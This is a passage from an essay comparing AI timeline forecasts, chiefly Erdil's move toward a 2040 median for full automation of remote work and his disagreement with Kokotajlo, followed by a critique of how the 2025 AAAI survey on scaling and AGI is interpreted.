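### Erdil's forecast of 2040

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long had later AI timelines than Kokotajlo. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil estimated how long it would be before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, or about 2063. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil expected the full automation of remote work, by which he meant "literally everything", to take about 30 years. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040.

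The milestones differ slightly, but the median moved about 23 years closer in three years, which is a large change for someone who gives benchmarks relatively little weight.

Erdil's earlier reasons concerned what models lacked. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines. Agency and common sense remained difficult for models even as their reasoning improved. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, an unofficial account of the same conversation, Erdil stressed that models with advanced recall of knowledge still failed at simple tasks that depend on context. Knowledge entered this argument as evidence that a model could have plenty of it and still be far from replacing workers.

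In the November 2026 discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about research. Kokotajlo expects AI to improve its own software so efficiently that it makes years of progress in months, without more computing power or new outside data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance within three years, and he does not base that estimate on what models know.

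Erdil's two figures are consistent only if there is a fast scenario and a slow one. If the fast scenario has a 20% chance and leads to full automation well before 2040, the other 80% must contribute 30 percentage points for the overall median to be 2040. That implies a 37.5% chance of full automation by 2040 if there is no early explosion, so Erdil's median for the slow scenario is later than 2040. Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about how likely the fast scenario is, which the overall median doesn't show.

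### A doubt about the method, not a date

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey that people often cite as evidence for long timelines. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% from universities and 19% from companies.

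The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the reasons for skepticism given by the 24-person panel behind AAAI (2025). The panel thought current systems were poor at long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously, had no structured memory of past events, and had weaknesses in dealing with the physical world. A shortage of facts is not among these reasons, and the report discusses factual accuracy and AGI in separate chapters.

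The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the recent progress in reasoning. The phrase "scaling current approaches" has also become harder to interpret, because respondents might disagree about whether the growth of reinforcement learning since then is scaling or a new approach.

Even a clear list of missing abilities would not be enough to date AGI's arrival. Someone who thinks current approaches are insufficient will expect AGI soon if a better approach seems close, and much later if nobody seems to know how to find one. In 2025, for example, Khoja believed that AGI needed a breakthrough in continual learning, but still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.
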